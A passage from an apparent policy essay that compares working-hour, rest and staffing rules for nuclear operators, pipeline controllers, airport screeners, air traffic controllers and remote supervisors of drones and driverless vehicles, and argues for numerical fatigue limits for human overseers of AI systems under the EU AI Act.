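of work, two more than the limit, and the operator would have only eight hours off before Wednesday's shift. The latest the operator can stay is 9 p.m., which brings the 48-hour total to exactly 26 and leaves exactly 10 hours for rest.

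The manager also needs someone on Sunday. By Saturday evening the operator has worked 62 hours, so the seven-day limit leaves

72 − 62 = 10 hours

for Sunday, which is not enough for a full shift. The operator can work those 10 hours and finish the week at 72.

A plant cannot schedule such weeks indefinitely, because it must either give workers a minimum number of days off or limit their average week to 54 hours. For operators on 12-hour shifts, the first option requires an average of two and a half days off a week, which leaves 4.5 × 12 = 54 hours of work. Maintenance workers on the same shifts need only two days off, which allows 60 hours, while security staff need three, which allows 48. A plant that chooses the 54-hour average can therefore schedule fewer hours for its maintenance workers and more for its security staff.

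A plant can still concentrate hours under the 54-hour weekly average. Over six weeks, the longest averaging period the rule allows, the limit comes to 324 hours. An operator could work 72 hours a week for four weeks in a row, provided that the other two weeks in every six-week period totaled no more than 36 hours. According to the notice of the amendment in the Federal Register (2011), the industry group NEI proposed averaging the 54 hours over a calendar quarter. That would have allowed nine 72-hour weeks in a row, followed by four weeks totaling 54 hours.

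The roster would still be legal with night shifts from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., because the totals are the same. But after the extended shift, the operator would get home on Wednesday morning and have to sleep in daylight. The definition of a day off, a calendar day on which the person does not start a shift, also favors the employer more at night. Someone who works through Thursday night, goes home at 7 a.m. on Friday and returns at 7 a.m. on Saturday counts as having had Friday off.

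Section 26.205 partly makes up for this with a general duty to schedule work to prevent fatigue from the length, frequency or order of shifts. An inspector could use that duty against an exhausting series of night shifts that stayed within every limit. The inspector would then face the same difficulty as an authority applying "necessary support" in the EU AI Act, but only for rosters within the fixed limits.

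### Waivers, fatigue assessments and records

The plant would need a waiver to keep the operator for a full 12 hours on Sunday. Section 26.207 allows one only if a senior manager decides that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety, or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face and consider the hours worked over at least the past 14 days, the effect of the time of day and the risks of the task.

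The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* gives an example in which a piece of safety equipment fails and four people have to repair it in two teams that alternate 12-hour shifts for more than a day. All four will exceed a limit. The shift manager has to decide only once that the repair justifies waivers, but a supervisor must assess each person no more than four hours before each period of work. These repeated assessments make waivers laborious, which gives the plant a reason to have enough staff.

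Section 26.211 also requires a fatigue assessment when someone notices that a worker is not alert, when a worker reports being too tired to do the job, and after certain accidents and errors. If a colleague raised the concern, someone else must carry out the assessment. The company may not conclude that a worker is fit just because their hours were within the limits. This matters for an operator who has worked only eight hours but was up all night with a sick child.

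The plant's written procedures must explain what happens when a worker declares fatigue and how the worker can dispute the result of an assessment. If someone working under a waiver declares that they are too tired to continue, section 26.209 requires the company to stop them at once, unless they must stay to meet another NRC requirement, such as the minimum control-room crew. In that case, the company must act immediately to find a replacement. Because tired people are poor judges of their own fatigue, this right to stop is more useful alongside the limits than in place of them.

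American pilot rules divide the responsibility in a similar way. An airline may not assign a flight to a pilot who is too tired to fly safely, and the pilot may not accept it. Before each flight, pilots must also confirm that they are fit for duty.

Nuclear companies must keep records of hours, waivers and fatigue assessments for at least three years. Once a year they must review how well they controlled hours, paying particular attention to people who averaged more than 54 hours a week, received more than one waiver or had a fatigue assessment. They must also use the hours and waivers to judge whether they have enough staff for each covered job. An AI deployer could do much of this with data it already has, because logins show when overseers worked, though not how much they slept.

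### Minimum control-room crews

Section 50.54(m) of the same regulations separately sets the minimum number of licensed staff on each shift. Without it, a company could comply with every hours limit and still leave one well-rested operator alone with a reactor. A plant with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators when the reactor is running, and one of each when it is shut down. Two running reactors need two senior operators and three operators if they share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate control rooms.

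The rule also requires a senior operator to be in the control room at all times while a reactor is running, and a licensed operator to be at the controls. The crew must be on site even if nothing happens all night, which the EU AI Act's two-person check does not require.

The crew rule does not limit hours, so four exhausted people would satisfy it. Together, though, the two rules imply a minimum workforce that neither of them states. Four licensed people around the clock make

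4 × 168 = 672 hours

of work a week. At the maximum average of 54 hours each, the plant needs

672 / 54 = 12.4

people, and therefore at least 13. That leaves hardly any slack for holidays, illness or training. With 20 people in five crews, each would spend an average of 33.6 hours a week on shift, which leaves time for training and for covering absences.

The hours limits and the minimum crew size can conflict if the plant has too few people. In the roster example, the relief operator failed to arrive on Tuesday. If the crew had no one to spare, sending the first operator home at 9 p.m. would satisfy the hours limits but leave the crew below its minimum. Plants' operating conditions typically allow a crew to be short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, so the manager would have until 11 p.m. to find someone. A legislator who adopted only an hours limit for AI overseers would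 avoid this conflict, but employers could then send a tired overseer home and leave nobody watching the system.

The NRC no longer applies a fixed crew table to every new reactor. In March 2026 it issued Part 53, an alternative set of rules for many types of reactor. Under Part 53, according to the eCFR, the NRC approves a staffing plan for each plant as part of its operating licence. This approach could suit AI systems, which vary even more than reactors do, but it requires a regulator with the staff and expertise to examine each plan before the system starts. The EU AI Act requires nothing similar of deployers.

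Another proposal, from September 2026, would change the rules for existing plants as well. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), a report for the industrial safety site ISSSource, lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the proposal's aims. The summary does not mention changing the number of staff on each shift.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The standard hours limits for American nuclear workers and lorry drivers remain in force, but both regulators are considering exceptions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal on security and fitness for duty published on 26 June, would let companies use looser limits during a "sequestration event", when staff must stay on site because of, for example, a severe storm or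 a public health emergency.

During such an event, people could work up to 86 hours in any seven days instead of 72. The 16-hour limit and the 10-hour break would remain, but the 48-hour limit and the 34-hour break would not apply. Nor would the 54-hour average. Workers could do 12-hour shifts on 14 days in a row and would need six days off in any 30. That allows

24 × 12 = 288 hours

in 30 days, or about 67 hours a week. The company would have to record its reasons and return to the normal limits within 60 days of the start of the event.

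The proposal to loosen limits on working hours at nuclear plants during emergencies comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it would exempt plants from the limits on request if they managed fatigue in other ways. Under the proposal, a company could use the looser limits without asking first. The case for looser limits is reasonable if a flood prevents relief crews from reaching the plant. But staff who have to sleep at work during an emergency may rest badly, so the rule would allow the longest hours when they are likely to sleep worst.

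The proposal would also end the annual reports in which companies tell the NRC about waivers and fatigue management. The NRC argues that the reports show few waivers, and that their number has fallen since the limits took effect in 2009. Companies would still keep their records, and inspectors could ask for them, but the NRC would lose the yearly industry-wide figures it is using to show that the limits work. The proposal would also let trained supervisors carry out more fatigue assessments by video, as long as another trained person was in the room with the worker.

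The same document would drop the requirement that plants have at least ten armed responders to defend them against an attack, and let each company work out its own minimum. In announcing the package, the NRC (2026) described a move from prescriptive requirements to performance-based standards. Yet the proposal still sets numerical limits on hours, even for emergencies. The agency apparently trusts companies more to decide how many guards they need than to decide how long people can work.

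None of this has taken effect. Comments were originally due on 27 July, but the NRC extended the deadline (NRC, *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). In late October the agency finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order. That rule concerns the evidence companies can use to license new reactor designs (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

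The NRC can also relax the limits for a single plant. For up to 60 days from 6 January 2026, it let some workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan follow the looser limits meant for maintenance shutdowns, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. A second exemption followed for March and April. The shutdown limits require only one day off in seven for maintenance workers, so they could work six 12-hour shifts, or 72 hours, every week.

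Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026 for very small reactors, would go further. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would let companies choose the existing fitness-for-duty rules, a more flexible version or, in some cases, a programme of their own design. A company could design its own programme only if the reactor needs no human action to keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem, or if no credible human error could cause a larger dose. For comparison, the annual limit for nuclear workers is 5 rem. The company would still have to convince the NRC that its programme was effective and suited to the risk.

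This test concerns how much safety depends on a person being alert. An AI law could use a similar test, with strict limits for a gas network operator whose missed alarm could cause an explosion and lighter requirements where the system shuts itself down safely. It would be harder to apply, because a company can calculate a radiation dose but has no comparable unit for the harm of unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

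In road transport, a 2020 amendment extended the EU's duty-time rules, Regulation 561/2006, to vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods between countries, starting on 1 July 2026. The United States is instead testing whether its limits could be more flexible. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2026) reported in August that it had completed small trials for two pilot programmes, each with nine drivers, and would start the full programmes in 2027.

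Drivers must normally finish all driving within 14 hours of coming on duty. One programme described in FMCSA's notice *Hours of Service of Drivers* would let them pause that window for up to three hours a day while they rest or wait at a loading dock. A driver who started at 6 a.m. could then drive until 11 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. Sleeping during the pause could make the late driving safer, but waiting at a dock would only lengthen the day. The agency says it will watch for customers who use the flexibility to keep drivers waiting.

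The other programme concerns drivers who split their 10 hours off duty into two periods. Safety+Health's *FMCSA announces pilot programs on trucker hours of service, asks for comment* notes that one period must currently include at least seven hours in the lorry's sleeping compartment. The pilot would reduce this to five. A driver could then take two five-hour rests, neither long enough for a full night's sleep, though the two together might be enough.

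Each programme will include 256 drivers for four months, who will spend the first month under the current rules for comparison. The remaining three months amount to only 64 years of driving per programme. Serious crashes are too rare for that much driving to show a modest change in risk, so the results will have to depend mostly on indirect measures such as sleep and alertness.

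## Rules for people who watch screens and automated systems

Pipeline controllers, airport X-ray screeners and air traffic controllers mostly watch screens and step in when something looks wrong. Their work is closer to AI oversight than that of pilots and lorry drivers, who spend most of a shift operating a machine. All three screen-watching jobs have their own rules on fatigue or breaks, and some governments have begun to regulate the people who supervise drones and driverless vehicles.

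### Pipeline control rooms

A pipeline controller may sit hundreds of miles from the pipe, watching pressures, flows and alarms on a computer system that can also close valves and stop pumps. US pipeline regulations cover the job in two nearly identical sections, 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as oil. Via (2024), in *Safety First*, a fatigue newsletter for controllers, explains that the federal pipeline regulator set fatigue requirements because fatigue can significantly affect controllers' performance.

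Each pipeline company must set a maximum limit on its controllers' hours, but the regulations do not give a number. In 2006, Congress told the regulator to make companies set their own limits. A company may depart from its limit only in an emergency, when the safe operation of the pipeline requires it. An inspector can therefore check that a limit exists and that the company keeps to it, but the clause requiring a limit gives the inspector little basis for calling 14 hours too long.

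The duty on rest is more exact. Shift lengths and rotations must leave controllers enough time off to get eight hours of continuous sleep. Suppose a controller travels 45 minutes each way and needs two hours at home to eat, wash and deal with family. The time off must then be at least

8 + 1.5 + 2 = 11.5 hours

so a daily 12-hour shift only just fits and a 13-hour shift does not. The sleep requirement in effect caps the shift, even though the company chooses its own hours limit. It works less well after a night shift, because a controller with the same 12 hours off has to sleep in daylight.

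Companies must also train controllers and their supervisors to recognise the effects of fatigue and understand how activities outside work contribute to it. Training the supervisors is probably more useful, because they may spot fatigue that a controller has missed.

Under a separate workload requirement, a pipeline company must monitor the content and volume of the activity it directs to each controller at least once each calendar year, to make sure that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The review covers general activity as well as alarms, so it includes phone calls and paperwork. A hospital could do much the same calculation for the clinician covering thirty beds, but pipeline companies are required to do it. A yearly review can still miss short surges in workload. A controller who averages six alarms an hour may face forty in ten minutes when a compressor fails.

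Operators of gas networks with fewer than 250,000 connections have to follow the fatigue rules but do not have to carry out the workload review. Neither section limits how long a controller can watch the screens without a break.

### X-ray screeners at EU airports

Baggage screeners look for rare dangerous objects among ordinary ones, a task much like the one in Mackworth's experiments. EU law limits how long they do this without a break. Under point 4.1.2.11 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The same 20-minute limit applies to hold baggage and cargo. Researchers have since tested in the field whether 20 minutes is the right limit.

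The 10 minutes are a break from images and need not be a rest. A screener can spend them searching bags or directing passengers, which makes the rule much cheaper to follow. Three people can keep two screens going all day if a different one steps away every 10 minutes, and the third person is still doing useful work. In an eight-hour shift with no other breaks, each of them reviews images for at most

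16 × 20 = 320 minutes

or five hours and 20 minutes.

The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. This exception makes sense for screeners because the gaps between passengers at a quiet checkpoint already break up the task. Copying it for AI overseers would be risky, since the warehouse operator may see nothing noteworthy for two hours but cannot look away during that time. A reviewer with a fast queue of scans or flagged posts is closer to the screener, so the wording would need little change for that job.

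The regulation also sets standards for software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. An airport with this software can compare its screeners' detection rates early and late in a shift.

The regulation does not cover shift length or rest between shifts, which are left to general employment law. A screener could be fifteen hours into a shift at 4 a.m. and still comply by stepping away every 20 minutes. For hold baggage, the regulation requires a supervisor who is responsible for the team's make-up, training and quality of work, but it does not specify how large the team must be.

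### Air traffic controllers

American and EU law take different approaches to air traffic controllers. Section 65.47 of the US federal aviation regulations sets numerical limits for certificated control tower operators. Except in an emergency, they may work no more than 10 hours in a row and must have at least eight hours' rest before working again within the same 24 hours. They must also get 24 hours off in every seven days.

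Under these limits, a controller could work 10 hours, rest for eight and start again, completing eight shifts, or 80 hours, before the day off. Each shift would start six hours earlier in the day than the last, so the controller's sleeping hours would keep changing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies stricter rules to the controllers it employs. In April 2024 it announced that they would get 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 before and after a midnight shift.

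EU Regulation 2017/373 requires each air traffic control provider to write a rostering system and lists what the system must specify. The list includes

- the maximum length of a duty period and the maximum number of working days in a row
- the longest time a controller may work traffic without a break, and the ratio of duty to breaks
- the minimum rest between duties, with a separate minimum after night duty
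- the maximum number of night duties in a row.

The provider chooses every number, but has to consult its controllers or their representatives while it develops and applies the system. These rules give an inspector more to check than the EU AI Act's requirement of "necessary support" does. A provider that has no maximum for time without a break is plainly in breach, and one that has a maximum must keep to it. The inspector would still have trouble showing that a four-hour maximum was too long.

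Britain's traditional scheme for air traffic controllers' hours, known as SRATCOH, normally allows two hours of controlling before a break of at least 30 minutes. When traffic is light and sporadic, a controller can work for up to four hours, followed by a longer break. The two-hour limit is six times the limit for X-ray screeners, which is defensible because a busy controller talks to pilots and makes decisions almost continuously, while a screener mostly looks. But allowing longer spells in light traffic makes sense only if the main danger is overload. If the difficulty for someone overseeing an AI system is staying alert when nothing happens, a quiet night would be a reason for shorter spells.

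Train dispatchers, who also direct traffic from a desk, have a simpler limit. Federal railway law allows them nine hours of duty in a 24-hour period at an office with two or more shifts, and 12 hours at an office with one. In most busy offices, their legal maximum is therefore lower than that of train crews.

### Drones that fly themselves

The drone rules come closest to AI oversight in subject matter, because the person on duty supervises aircraft that largely fly themselves. Part 107, the current US regulation for small commercial drones, allows a remote pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time without an FAA waiver. It does not limit the pilot's hours.

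In August 2025 the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed a new Part 108 for routine drone flights that nobody on the ground can see. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final text had been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July and that the rule was legally due by 7 December. The rule is not yet final, so the numbers below, which come from the proposal, could change.

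The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would directly oversee the aircraft. According to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the flight training company Pilot Institute, a coordinator could watch several drones at once. Automation would handle most of the flying, and the controls would give the coordinator only limited ways to intervene. To qualify, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular drone model.

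Proposed section 108.330 would limit operations staff to 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week. They would need 10 hours of continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. The weekly limit is much the stricter of the two. A coordinator who worked three 14-hour days would have

50 − (3 × 14) = 8 hours

left for the rest of the week. American airline pilots and nuclear plant workers both have higher weekly limits. On the other hand, the daily limit in the Pilot Institute's outline is the same at night as in the daytime, and the outline includes no limit on unbroken time at the screen. A coordinator could therefore watch drones through a 14-hour night, provided the company stayed within the weekly total. Recreational flyers would be exempt from the duty and rest rules.

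Other parts of the proposal have been more disputed than the hours limits. NAAA, the trade association for American agricultural aviation, said the limits were of "peripheral interest" and called the right-of-way changes "the most dangerous prospect". When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right-of-way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position.

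Part 108 would also regulate how many aircraft one person oversees, but it would not set one number for everyone. A company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). According to the Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would have to publish the ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions. The company's operations manual would have to state the number of operations staff and what each does.

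Suppose a delivery company flies 100 drones, the most that the proposal allows under a delivery permit, for 14 hours a day, seven days a week. If the manufacturer's ratio is 20 drones to one coordinator, the company needs five coordinators at a time. That makes

5 × 14 × 7 = 490 hours

of work a week, and at 50 hours each the company needs at least 10 people. With a ratio of 50 to one, it would need four. The ratio matters more here than any plausible change to the hours limit, because cutting the week from 50 hours to 40 would add only three people to the team of 10.

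A manufacturer has a commercial reason to publish a high ratio, but under the proposal it would have to show the FAA that its design met accepted standards before anyone could fly the aircraft under Part 108.

The words "emergency conditions" are important, because a ratio that works on an average day can fail badly on a bad one. Suppose each drone needs a person's attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 20 drones, the chance that two or more need attention at the same moment is

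1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 percent

With 50 drones it is about 9 percent. But a storm or a failed radio link can affect the whole fleet, and then the coordinator has 20 or 50 problems to handle at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this kind of problem in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut knocked out traffic lights, many of its cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and the company said the backlog delayed some responses.

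### Remote operators of driverless vehicles

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued a trial guide that lets fully automated taxis run without a safety officer on board, with the city government's consent and in areas it designates. The company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis. An inspector can check this ratio in minutes, but it stays the same whether each car needs help once an hour or once a week.

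Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals a need, for example by approving a manoeuvre it proposes or switching off the automated driving. If the vehicle puts itself into a safe state, the supervisor must contact the passengers. The Act does not require the supervisor to watch the road continuously. It also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor and does not limit working hours or require breaks.

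Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. An operator must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job competently. The Act sets no figures for working hours, rest or vehicles per person, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which a background paper for the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet, and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, when public safety requires it.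 A limit on fleet size does not fix the number of vehicles per operator, since a company could halve its fleet and its remote staff together. But the department could use the limit to lower that number, by holding a fleet at its current size until the company hired more remote staff.

The new rules also allow driverless lorries of 10,001 pounds or more, which must meet all applicable federal requirements for commercial vehicles. It has been unclear how far the federal limits on drivers' hours should extend to staff who help a lorry remotely without driving it. The federal lorry regulator asked the public about this in 2023.

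Even a strict ratio would not guarantee attention. The safety operator in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was sitting in the only car she had to watch and was still not paying attention.

### Which limits each rule uses

The table compares the five sets of rules that deal with working conditions in most detail. Part 108 appears as proposed.

| Workers | Working hours | Rest between shifts | Unbroken time on task | Staffing or workload |
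|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pipeline controllers | Company sets a maximum | Enough for 8 hours' continuous sleep | No limit | Yearly review of each controller's workload |
| EU X-ray screeners | No limit | No minimum | Normally 20 minutes, then 10 without images | Supervisor responsible for the hold baggage team |
| US tower controllers | 10 hours | 8 hours; 24 hours off in every 7 days | No limit | No requirement |
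| EU air traffic controllers | Provider sets a maximum | Provider sets a minimum | Provider sets a maximum | No number in the rostering rule |
| US drone coordinators (proposed) | 14 hours a day, 50 a week | 10 hours in every 24; one day off a week | None in the published outlines | No more aircraft than one person can safely manage; manufacturer publishes a ratio |

Part 108 is the closest precedent. It covers people who supervise an automated system, puts the main duties on the organisation that uses the system, and makes the manufacturer supply the ratio that the organisation needs to plan its staffing. The EU could adopt that last feature by adding one item to those Article 13 requires in the instructions for use. But nobody has yet worked under Part 108, so there is no record of whether manufacturers publish honest ratios or companies keep to them.

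The pipeline rules have been in force for more than a decade and are a better model for alert-triggered work. The intensive care clinician and the pipeline controller both need time to deal with each alarm, and a yearly workload review would suit a hospital about as well as a pipeline company. For continuous monitoring, lawmakers would have to combine rules. The warehouse operator needs the time to sleep that pipeline controllers get, and something like the limit on unbroken watching that applies to screeners, without the exception for quiet periods.

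The X-ray limit is the closest match for rapid case review, but it controls only how long people look, not how fast. Screeners must step away after 20 minutes whether they pass three bags a minute or ten. A recruiter who spends 36 seconds on each application would gain little from a break every 20 minutes. That job needs a limit on cases per hour, which none of these rules sets.

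## The case for numerical limits in the law

Numerical limits would give deployers figures instead of general words such as "necessary support". A law could set a maximum duty period and a minimum rest for every overseer of a high-risk system. It could also limit how long people who monitor continuously can watch without a break, and how many cases per hour people who review outputs can handle. The argument for figures is that neither overseers nor their employers can be relied on to decide how much work is too much. American nuclear regulators also tried softer wording for more than two decades, but it failed to control working hours.

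### Why overseers and employers should not set the limit

Tired people are poor judges of their own fatigue, as Rogers found among nurses. NRC (2005), the notice that proposed the current nuclear limits, adds that people can fall asleep at work for a few seconds, respond to nothing in that time and never know they slept. An overseer who lapsed in this way would not know to report it.

The notice also compares fatigue with drinking. In two studies, people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. Nuclear plants already used a breath-test cutoff of 0.04 percent and did not let workers judge their own sobriety. An overseer who gets up at 7 a.m. and is still on duty at 2 a.m. has been awake for 19 hours, but the EU AI Act sets no equivalent cutoff for fatigue.

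The employer can count the hours its staff work but has a financial reason to allow too many. In an example with invented figures, a gas company needs one person to watch its software for all 168 hours of the week. Three people could do this at 56 hours each, or four at 42. The fourth would cost €60,000 a year and prevent an average of €150,000 of harm, but most of that harm would fall on people who live near the pipes, and the company would pay for only €30,000 of it. Society would gain €90,000 a year from the hire, but the company would lose €30,000. Any employer that pays for staff and bears only part of the harm has a similar incentive.

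Courts could remove this incentive by making the company pay for all the harm, but they would often struggle to tell which errors fatigue had caused. *Fatigue of Workers at Nuclear Power Plants* (Travers, 2001), which asked the NRC's commissioners to approve work on a rule, concluded that investigators can document inattention or a risky decision but cannot objectively prove that fatigue was the underlying cause. Working hours are easier to prove, and an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong.

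Negotiation between employers and workers may not help either, because some workers want the long hours. The Union of Concerned Scientists recalls that when the NRC discussed limits, a union and a society of reactor operators worried about lost overtime pay and warned that people might take second jobs to replace it. In 2010, Erik Erb and 91 co-signers asked the NRC to reduce the required average of three days off a week for security officers on 12-hour shifts, but later withdrew the petition, according to *Minimum Day Off Requirement for Security Officers*. An employer and an employee may both be happy with a 72-hour week, but the people who depend on the employee's alertness have no say in it.

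A numerical limit makes it easier for workers who want to stop to do so. Without one, they have to persuade a manager who needs the post filled that they are too tired to continue. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in 2002 the NRC identified cases in which employers had forced exhausted people to work or fired them for refusing. Under a legal maximum, workers only have to show that they have reached the limit, and an inspector can check their hours against login records.

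Limits on fatigue would also be consistent with the EU AI Act's reliance on overseers to catch AI systems' errors. When overseers perform worse, the risk that the Act is meant to reduce increases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 serious errors a year and a rested overseer misses 100 of them, or 10 percent. The NRC cites research suggesting that fatigue from long hours can multiply human errors by more than two or three. If the multiplier is 2.5, the overseer misses 250 errors, even though the software is no worse. The true figure may well be lower, since the reviews of long working days described earlier found increases in accidents of 24 and 100 percent.

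Nuclear companies argued that their automated safety systems were an important protection against tired workers' mistakes. The NRC did not accept this as a reason to permit fatigue, partly because its minimum crew sizes assumed that every member was fit for duty. An AI deployer that counts an overseer as a safeguard also assumes that the overseer is fit for duty.

### How nuclear guidance became a binding rule

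The NRC issued its first policy on fatigue in February 1982. That June, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours* (Eisenhut, 1982) asked plants to add a revised version to their procedures. The policy aimed for an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week, with enough staff to avoid "routine heavy use of overtime". When plants needed a lot of overtime, nobody was supposed to work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 24 hours in any 48-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days, and workers were to get eight hours off between shifts. Managers could authorise exceptions in "very unusual circumstances". Unlike the present hours limits, the letter also encouraged plants to relieve operators at the controls periodically and give them other duties, which would have helped with the vigilance decrement.

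The guidance had numbers from the start, but its wording was weak. Plants' own versions mostly described what "should" happen, and the NRC later admitted that it had never defined terms such as "unforeseen problems" and "temporary basis". Only three-quarters of companies had put the numbers into their plants' technical specifications, which are part of the operating licence. Plants also disagreed about which hours counted.

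Companies also had a binding general duty under the fitness-for-duty regulations, which required "reasonable assurance" that workers were not impaired from any cause. The NRC found it hard to use this duty against excessive overtime, because without a numerical limit a wide range of practices could pass as reasonable. This is the closest precedent for the "necessary support" that the EU AI Act requires, and it suggests that European inspectors will have the same trouble.

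In 1985, Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Recommendations for NRC Policy on Shift Scheduling and Overtime* advised the NRC to make plants seek approval before adopting routine 12-hour shifts. NRC's *Nuclear Plant Staff Working Hours* (1991) describes an accident in October 1990 at the Braidwood plant in Illinois. Technical staff were running two tests at once on a shut-down reactor and opened one valve before they had fully closed another. About 620 gallons of coolant escaped, and hot water sprayed three people. Inspectors concluded that fatigue from excessive overtime was a main contributor.

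The same notice lists routine breaches at other plants. Operations staff at Zion regularly exceeded the guidelines. At Sequoyah, inspectors checked one week of records and found 23 cases of overtime beyond the limits without adequate paperwork, and five approvals prepared after the fact. Callaway had used a single authorisation to cover all of one contractor's safety workers.

Barry Quigley, a senior reactor operator, petitioned for binding limits on 28 September 1999. He argued that competition in the electricity market was leaving fewer people to work longer hours (summarised in NRC 1999). He agreed that few significant events had an established link to fatigue, but blamed poor reporting. In an NRC database, the agency's inspection reports listed 59 cases of excessive overtime or acute fatigue, while the companies' own reports listed three.

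The database contained 90 entries attributed to fatigue and 9,725 for problems that fatigue can cause, such as inattention and poor work practices. Quigley thought it highly unlikely that fatigue explained less than 1 percent of these problems, since transport investigators had linked it to between 21 and 33 percent of consequential events. This comparison is loose, because serious transport accidents and everyday lapses at a power plant may have different causes. The gap between 59 and three is better evidence of under-reporting, although inspectors and companies may have been recording slightly different things.

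Quigley also pointed out that the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after inspectors discovered operators asleep in the control room, without waiting for fatigue to cause an accident. It had acted against drugs and alcohol on similarly little evidence of accidents. He proposed limits of 60 hours a week and 108 hours in two weeks while a plant was running, and 72 and 132 hours during shutdowns. He also wanted to stop 16-hour shifts from running through the night. A worker who gets up at 8 a.m. for a shift from 3 p.m. to 7 a.m. will have been awake for 23 hours by the end.

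The NRC received 176 letters about the petition, and 157 supported a rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking About Working Hour Limits* (2000). The plants' owners and NEI, their trade body, replied that existing rules were adequate and new ones would be an excessive burden.

The agency's staff then examined the companies' practices. Travers notes that about a third of respondents to an NEI survey were authorising more than a thousand exceptions a year, and one reported up to 7,500. At 8 of 36 sites, more than a fifth of the workers covered by the policy worked over 600 hours of overtime a year, or about 12 hours a week. NEI argued that the average number of exceptions per person was small. Travers answered that fatigue affects individuals at particular times, so a workforce average could hide it.

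The staff agreed with the industry that investigators had attributed only a few events to fatigue, and that events of all kinds were becoming less common. They based their case for a rule on research into long hours and on evidence that the guidance had failed to limit those hours. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but the nuclear record does not show that tired workers caused many accidents.

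After the attacks of September 2001, some of the numbers also proved wrong. Security officers complained of exhaustion from months of overtime. The NRC checked their hours and found that most had stayed within the guidelines while working up to 60 hours a week. The guidelines capped work at 72 hours in seven days but set no limit over a longer period, so they allowed 60-hour weeks indefinitely.

NRC (2008) announced the final rule on 31 March 2008, 26 years after the first policy and eight and a half years after the petition. The rule made the limits mandatory, defined which hours count, allowed exceptions only for safety or security, and lengthened the normal break between shifts from eight hours to ten. It also raised one limit from 24 to 26 hours of work in any 48. Instead of giving minimum days off, plants can now follow a 54-hour weekly average, which is equivalent to Quigley's 108 hours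 in two weeks.

Companies then granted far fewer waivers. *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports an NRC analysis that counted 3,800 waivers at all American reactors in 2010 and 338 in 2015. Before the rule, a single respondent to the NEI survey had approved almost twice the 2010 total in one year, though the limits had since changed, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones. The figures suggest that companies learned to schedule within binding limits, but they do not measure whether workers made fewer mistakes.

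Complying with the limits cost money. *NRC approves work-hour limits for some plant workers* (The Patriot-News, 2007) reported that Exelon, which owned ten nuclear plants, expected to hire more security staff to reduce overtime. The NRC had estimated that its whole revision of the fitness-for-duty rules would cost the industry $469 million to $730 million in present value, even though the drug and alcohol provisions would save money.

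### Regulating the whole system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the decision. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they wrongly assume that the person's strengths will fill the machine's gaps. People and machines also create new problems together, for example when a person trusts the machine too much or has to take control from it suddenly. The law should therefore regulate the whole system, including the technology, the person's training and the organisation's decisions about workload and authority.

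Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to begin by stating the human overseer's purpose, which also helps to decide where limits on hours belong. An overseer who is there to correct errors has to be alert. One who is there so that a rejected applicant can deal with a human being may need patience and authority more than vigilance. If the overseer's real function is to take the blame when something goes wrong, which they call being a "liability sponge", rest will not improve the oversight.

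Crootof and colleagues describe three American examples of regulation that takes human limitations seriously:

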